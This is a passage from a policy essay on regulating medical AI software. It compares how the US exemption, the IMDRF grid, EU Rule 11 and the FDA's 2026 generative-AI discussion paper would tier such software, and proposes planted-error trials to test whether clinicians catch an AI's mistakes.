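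The test should cover missing information as well as false statements, because a checker can be good at catching one and nearly useless at catching the other. It should include only cases that the developer hasn't used to improve either product. The developer also shouldn't have trained the report system to satisfy the same checker, because the remaining errors would then tend to be those the checker misses.

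Small changes to an AI checker can invalidate earlier results. In an audit of three commercial AI scribes, changing only the AI judge's instructions raised the share of suspected errors that it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend locking the judge's model, instructions and settings before testing it, and treating the judge as new after any update to the model. They add that in a 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices, the FDA asks how a developer should evaluate an AI agent that supervises another, but does not say what evidence is needed when an AI judge's scores determine a change to a product.

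After release, experts would have to review a random sample of the outputs that the checker passed, because nobody else would be looking for errors in them. For long cancer reports this would be slow and expensive, since the experts couldn't rely on the checker to save time. But they would review only a sample, whereas without a reliable checker a doctor would have to do this work for every patient.

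## What else could set the tier, and what part could verifiability play?

Doctors can't yet rely on AI checkers to find every error in a long report, so a regulator might prefer to set the tier by something other than the user's ability to check. The main alternatives are based on what the software does and how much harm a mistake could cause. Each still relies on some assumption about the person reading the output.

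### The role of the information

In 2014 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, published the grid that the FDA borrowed for its 2019 draft guidance and later dropped. The grid rates medical software by how serious the patient's condition is and what role the software's information plays. Official EU guidance uses the same grid to interpret European device law, so the table lists the IMDRF category first and the EU class second.

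| Patient's condition | Treats or diagnoses | Drives a decision | Informs a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV; class III | III; class IIb | II; class IIa |
| Serious | III; class IIb | II; class IIa | I; class IIa |
| Non-serious | II; class IIa | I; class IIa | I; class IIa |

Software that only informs a decision gets a lower rating because a professional will weigh its information against everything else they know. The framework assumes they can do this and has no separate test of whether the information is easy to check.

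The framework does make one adjustment for the user. If a lay person uses the software for a serious condition without professional support, it treats the condition as critical. The patient's condition is the same, so the higher rating must reflect the lay user's weaker ability to judge and act on the output.

### The harm from a wrong decision

Rule 11 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation classifies software mainly by the harm it could cause. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa by default. It moves to class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or lead to surgery, and to class III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration. All other software is in class I, except for some that monitors the body.

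The step from class I to class IIa matters most to developers because they can usually certify class I software themselves, but an independent assessor called a notified body must review software in class IIa or above. Khan and Saeed (2026) explain in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* that a medical device that contains AI and needs this review is also high-risk under the AI Act.

Rule 11 is hard to game because a developer can't get a lower class by adding a link to a guideline. The link doesn't change what a wrong decision could do. But almost any treatment decision could kill somebody, so a literal reading of the rule might put a program that suggests a common antibiotic in class III, since a patient with an allergy could die. The EU guidance avoids this result by applying the IMDRF grid, which brings back the assumption that a person will weigh the information. In December 2025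 the European Commission proposed revising Rule 11 as part of a wider reform of device law.

### The FDA's 2026 discussion paper

The FDA suggested another grid on 18 August 2026 in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The agency describes the document as a request for comment. It is not draft guidance, proposes no policy change, and leaves open whether the FDA has the legal power to do what it discusses. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, reports in *GenAI* that the FDA received more than 500 comments.

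One axis of the grid is how directive or independent the software is. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four positions on it:

- information that doesn't direct anyone, such as a risk score for heart disease
- information that directs an action, such as a strong recommendation to seek emergency care
- action under a professional's supervision
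- fully autonomous action

The other axis is how much harm a wrong output could cause if someone relied on it. According to *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash ranks low. Advice on adjusting an insulin dose is also only information, but it ranks high. Among autonomous actions, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

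The FDA judges how directive an output is by its substance. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that an output can become more directive as it becomes more specific and personal, even without words like "should". It also notes that adding "talk to your doctor" may not make the output less directive. A chatbot that starts with general information can also drift into giving instructions, so the FDA is considering how to assess whole conversations.

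Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is also "considering whether" software for patients carries greater risk because patients may be less able to judge an output's reliability. The FDA adds that this seems consistent with the independent-review test in the US exemption. According to Innolitics, such software may move up the grid's consequences axis. Crowell & Moring describe the same treatment of some laboratory tests, measurements and signal processing, since users often can't verify the basis of these outputs either.

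All of these moves are upwards. Poor verifiability can raise a product's tier in this scheme, but nothing suggests that a doctor's ability to check an output would lower it.

The consequences axis is an odd place to count a patient's limited ability to check. Suppose doctors miss 20 of every 100 errors in some kind of advice and patients miss 80. Four times as many errors get through with patients, but each does about the same harm. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the two axes to the probability and severity of harm in ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices. On that reading, missed errors belong with probability, on the other axis. Counting them under consequences also creates a practical problem. Insulin advice may already be at the top of that axis, so it couldn't move up for patients, even though errors in it are among the most dangerous to miss.

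The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) opposes any presumption that software for patients is riskier. The Chamber reasonably distinguishes information for a patient to discuss at a future appointment from a recommendation to change a drug dose immediately. But it also wants the consequences axis to reflect the presence and qualifications of any human reviewer, which would let developers claim credit for a check whose effectiveness nobody has measured.

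The Chamber also complains that companies and FDA reviewers have no consistent basis for placing a product on either axis. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the grid also doesn't determine whether software is a device, how much evidence each position would require, or how positions correspond to the existing device classes. Covington thinks formal policy could be months or years away.

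### Four possible roles for verifiability

Whichever scheme sets the basic tier, a legislator still has to decide how to treat verifiability. One option is an exemption, as in Criterion 4 of the US test for decision-support software. This gives developers the strongest incentive to show their sources, but also to make superficial changes in order to qualify. The Chamber, writing about the FDA's grid, warns that abrupt category lines encourage manufacturers to design around the line instead of reducing risk. The warning applies even more to an exemption, where one added disclosure can determine whether software faces full device regulation or none.

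Verifiability could instead be one factor among several, as it is for lay users in the IMDRF framework. A regulator could lower a product's tier by at most one step when there is good evidence that users check its output, and not at all if an error could kill someone. This limits the damage if the regulator misjudges how well users check. It is hard to choose how much weight to give verifiability. If a regulator averages several scores, a product with an excellent record on privacy and accuracy might get a low tier even though its users catch almost none of its errors.

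A legislator could also require systems within a tier to be verifiable by users, roughly as Article 14 of the AI Act does. Those systems would still be subject to testing and monitoring even if users fail to check the outputs, but a developer would gain nothing by making checking easier than the law requires.

The remaining option is to require the developer to prove verifiability. The regulator would set the tier by purpose and possible harm, and a developer could apply for a lower one by showing that typical users catch the product's errors. This follows Green's proposal that agencies produce evidence for any human oversight they rely on, and it resembles the car safety standard that allows reliance on drivers only if they can usually avoid the harm. It can also be combined with a duty to make checking possible. However, the proof might be expensive or easy to fake.

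### A trial with planted errors

The most direct proof would be a trial in which users review the product's outputs without knowing which ones contain errors. It could work as follows:

1. The developer and the regulator agree on the intended users, the task, the time allowed and the pass mark before the trial starts. The pass mark might be that users notice 90% of serious errors and reject no more than 10% of sound reports.
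2. Independent experts collect errors that the product has made in practice and write similar ones. These include false statements, missing studies, facts that belong to another patient and conclusions that don't follow from the evidence.
3. The experts put one serious error in about one report in ten. The reports keep their normal length, layout and links.
4. Typical users work through the reports at their usual pace, with their usual interruptions, and make the decision that each report is meant to support.
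5. An error counts as detected only if the user identifies the problem before making the decision. Rejecting the report for an unrelated reason does not count.
6. The experts publish the results separately for each kind of error and user.

The limit on rejecting sound reports is needed because a doctor could otherwise get a perfect score by rejecting everything. Errors also need to be fairly rare, since people tend to miss what they are looking for more often when it seldom appears. In Qazi and colleagues' second trial, half of the cases came with flawed advice, much more than a doctor would expect from a good product.

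The trial would need many planted errors to give a clear result. If doctors caught every error, 29 would be enough for 95% confidence that the detection rate was above 90%. But if the true rate were 95%, the trial would need about 180 errors for an 80% chance of passing. With an error in one report in ten, that means 1,800 reviews, or 30 each for 60 doctors. These figures assume that misses are independent. Some doctors are more careful than others and some errors are harder to see, so a real trial would need more errors.

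If a long report takes half an hour to review, the trial would use 900 hours of doctors' time. That would cost $135,000 at an assumed $150 an hour, nearly five times the current FDA fee for a 510(k) application. The developer would also have to pay the experts who write the errors and decide whether the faults that users report are real. A dose suggestion that takes two minutes to review would need only 60 hours of doctors' time, or $9,000. The trial is therefore cheapest for outputs that are quick to review, which are also most likely to deserve a lower tier. A small company whose system produces long reports might reasonably accept the higher tier and spend the money on accuracy instead.

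Developers could cheat by planting errors that are easy to see, recruiting leading specialists to test a product meant for junior doctors, or repeating the trial until they got a good result. An independent body should therefore choose the errors and recruit the users, and developers should have to register every attempt in advance.

A product can also raise its detection rate by making more obvious mistakes. Suppose it makes 50 subtle errors in a set of reports, and users catch 20% of them. If it also made 50 obvious errors in those reports, and users caught 95% of them, its detection rate would rise from 20% to 57.5%, but missed errors would rise too, from 40 to 42.5. The regulator should therefore also limit missed errors per 1,000 reports, which requires a separate test of how often the product is wrong.

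Even an honest trial probably overestimates how often people detect errors, because people tend to take more care when they know they are in a trial. Airports partly solve this with software that inserts fake images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage, then tells screeners about each fake after they respond. A hospital could similarly reveal each planted error as soon as the doctor approved the report, before anyone acted on it. But if the software failed to reveal an error, that error could harm a patient. A hospital would probably want to try this first with decisions that take days to carry out.

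The evidence would also go out of date, because a new model might make different errors or a new layout might hide the links. The FDA's paper discusses repeating benchmark tests after such changes, and whether closer monitoring after release could justify accepting more uncertainty before it. Innolitics strongly supports that trade-off, while Lenz notes that the FDA has been reluctant to make it in practice. Monitoring would help with verifiability only if it recorded whether users caught the product's errors, as well as how many it made.

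The FDA's suggested methods of clinical testing mostly measure the product's own performance. In a "shadow deployment", for example, the software runs in a working hospital, but nobody treating patients sees its output. This can show how often the software is wrong, but not whether a doctor would have noticed. A prospective study, in which doctors use the product on real cases, could measure both.

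### Validity cases

Three other kinds of proposal would replace assumptions about a system with evidence. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) proposes that an institution write a "Validity Case" for each important claim it bases on an AI output. The case states the claim, gives the evidence for it, and limits how far anyone may rely on it.

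One of their examples is software that accurately predicts how long job applicants will stay. An employer might read a low score as a sign of laziness and reject the applicant. But people also leave jobs because of bad conditions or better offers, so even an accurate prediction isn't evidence of laziness. The employer would have to find evidence that the applicant is lazy or drop the claim.

Their approach addresses a weakness in ordinary checking. Suppose a clinical summary turns "possible drug reaction" into "drug allergy". A doctor who follows the link will find a reaction mentioned in the record and may not notice that the summary made it sound certain. A validity case would have to show that the software preserves such distinctions. Mukundan and colleagues also say that assessors must consider whether people can detect errors and reverse their consequences. Verifiability is therefore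 one factor in their scheme, and they say that strength in one area should not hide a serious weakness in another.

The main drawback is that a validity case is itself a long argument drawing on many sources, written by an institution that wants a particular answer. A regulator reading it faces much the same problem as a doctor reading the cancer report, and may likewise struggle to notice what it leaves out. Regulators have more time than doctors and can demand the underlying data, which helps. But the proposal doesn't set one pass mark for every use, so two regulators could reach different decisions on the same case.

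### Statistical certificates

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose a numerical pass mark for AI systems. They point out that aviation rules allow a critical function such as flight control to fail no more than once in a billion hours, whereas no major AI law sets an acceptable failure rate. In their scheme, a public authority sets that rate and the range of inputs it applies to. A statistical test then estimates an upper limit on the system's failure rate, and the developer passes if that limit is no higher than the acceptable rate.

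The test, called RoMA, takes an input, makes many slightly altered copies, and records how confident the system is in its leading wrong answer for each copy. If these scores follow a bell curve, or can be mathematically adjusted to follow one, RoMA can estimate how often a random alteration would produce a confident mistake. An extended version repeats this for many inputs of one type. On aviation networks with about 300 neurons, which were small enough for an exact calculation, RoMA's estimates differed from the exact result by less than 1%.

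The bell-curve assumption greatly reduces the number of tests needed. Without it, a developer would need about 3,000 tests with no failures to be 95% confident that the failure rate was below one in 1,000, and about three billion for one in a billion. But Levy and Perl acknowledge that the assumption doesn't hold for every kind of system or input.

A bigger problem is that the test's definition of failure doesn't fit medical reports. It suits a program that sorts images into a few categories, where changing a few pixels shouldn't change the answer. A twelve-page report has no single correct category, and its worst fault may be a missing study. Small changes to the question wouldn't reveal that fault if every version of the report left out the same study. The scheme also covers only the system's own failures, so a certificate wouldn't show whether users catch them. The scheme could still usefully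 complement a planted-error trial, which measures whether users catch errors but not how often the product is wrong.

### Independent verification organisations

Under a third proposal, private bodies would do the testing. In the version promoted by Fathom, an American non-profit organisation, a government would set the outcomes it wants and license independent verification organisations to test systems against them. Developers could choose to take part, and those whose systems passed would get some protection if someone later sued them. Arnold & Porter report that the FDA, in its discussion paper, is considering a more modest idea: whether qualified third parties could maintain test data, run parts of an assessment or provide expert judges.

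Such bodies would be well suited to running planted-error trials. They could keep a secret stock of errors, recruit users that the developer hasn't chosen, and compare rival products under the same conditions. Regulators would find it hard to hire enough specialists to do this for every field.

The usual objection is that the developer pays the verifier and can choose the most lenient one. Europe has seen an example of this risk with the French company PIP, which sold breast implants filled with unapproved industrial silicone for years while a notified body was certifying its quality system. A regulator could reduce the risk by assigning verifiers at random and secretly repeating some of their tests. Protecting developers from lawsuits when they pass a test would also give them less reason to fix problems that the test doesn't cover. That protection would be especially hard to justify if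 nobody had tested whether users catch errors.

### One patient, three outputs

The schemes can put the same advice in very different risk tiers. For example, suppose an 82-year-old with an irregular heartbeat and a past stomach bleed has a routine appointment about preventing a stroke. Too little blood thinner could allow a stroke, and too much could cause a fatal bleed.

In one version, software suggests a reduced dose of apixaban to the doctor and links to the relevant lines of a guideline. In another, it gives the doctor a twelve-page report that compares several treatments, draws on 30 studies and recommends the same dose. In the third, it sends that report to the patient. The table is based on the assumption that the condition would count as serious under the IMDRF framework.

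| Scheme | Dose suggestion for the doctor | Report for the doctor | Report for the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| US exemption | Probably exempt, or a device whose rules the FDA doesn't intend to enforce | Unclear | Not exempt |
| IMDRF framework | II | II, or I if it only sets out the options | III, or II if it only sets out the options |
| EU Rule 11 | IIa under the guidance, III if read literally | The same | III if read literally, perhaps IIb under the guidance |
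| FDA discussion paper | Directs an action, with severe consequences | The same, or less directive if it only sets out the options | As for the doctor, but possibly higher on consequences |
| Planted-error trial with a 90% pass mark | Could pass | Unlikely to pass | Very unlikely to pass |

The last row is a prediction, because nobody has run these trials. Even the dose suggestion might fail. A doctor can check it in about a minute, but detection rates in several experiments described earlier were well below 90% for outputs that were quick to check.

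The IMDRF framework could give the doctor's report a lower risk rating than the dose suggestion, although the report is far harder to check. Under the framework, supporting the safe use of a drug counts as driving a decision, while collecting information about treatments only informs one. A developer could therefore get a lower rating by removing the final recommendation and leaving the doctor to work it out from the twelve-page report. The FDA's grid could have the same effect, since a report without a recommendation is less directive.

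Under the US exemption, the report for the doctor is the hardest case. It resembles the FDA's example of a program that ranks chemotherapy drugs, which is exempt if it identifies its studies and summarises how strong they are. The decision isn't urgent, so the doctor has time in the FDA's sense, but the FDA sets no limit on how long a review may take. Reading all 30 studies at 20 minutes each would take ten hours. The developer could plausibly argue that the doctor can review the report's basis, and a sceptic could just as plausibly reply that no doctor will spend that long on it.

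European law is clearer about whether the three products are devices. Khan and Saeed note that the same AI model can be lightly regulated when it does administrative work and become medical device software when it gives advice about a specific patient. In SNITEM (2017), the EU Court of Justice held that software is a device if it uses a patient's data to detect excessive doses. All three products would therefore probably need assessment by a notified body, and would be high-risk under the AI Act. Their class is still uncertain. Because a bleed could be fatal, the wording of Rule 11 points to class III, while the guidance could put the products for the doctor in class IIa, two steps lower. The class of the patient's product may also depend on whether a notified body follows the IMDRF's adjustment for lay users.

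The rules leave open whether a later appointment counts as a check on the patient's report. The developer could present the report as preparation for seeing a doctor, which the Chamber would consider much less risky than advice to change a dose at once. But a report that names one drug and one dose is still directive, even if it ends with "talk to your doctor", and the patient might halve their tablets the same evening. If the patient waits and brings the report, the doctor will have twelve unfamiliar pages to check during a short appointment.
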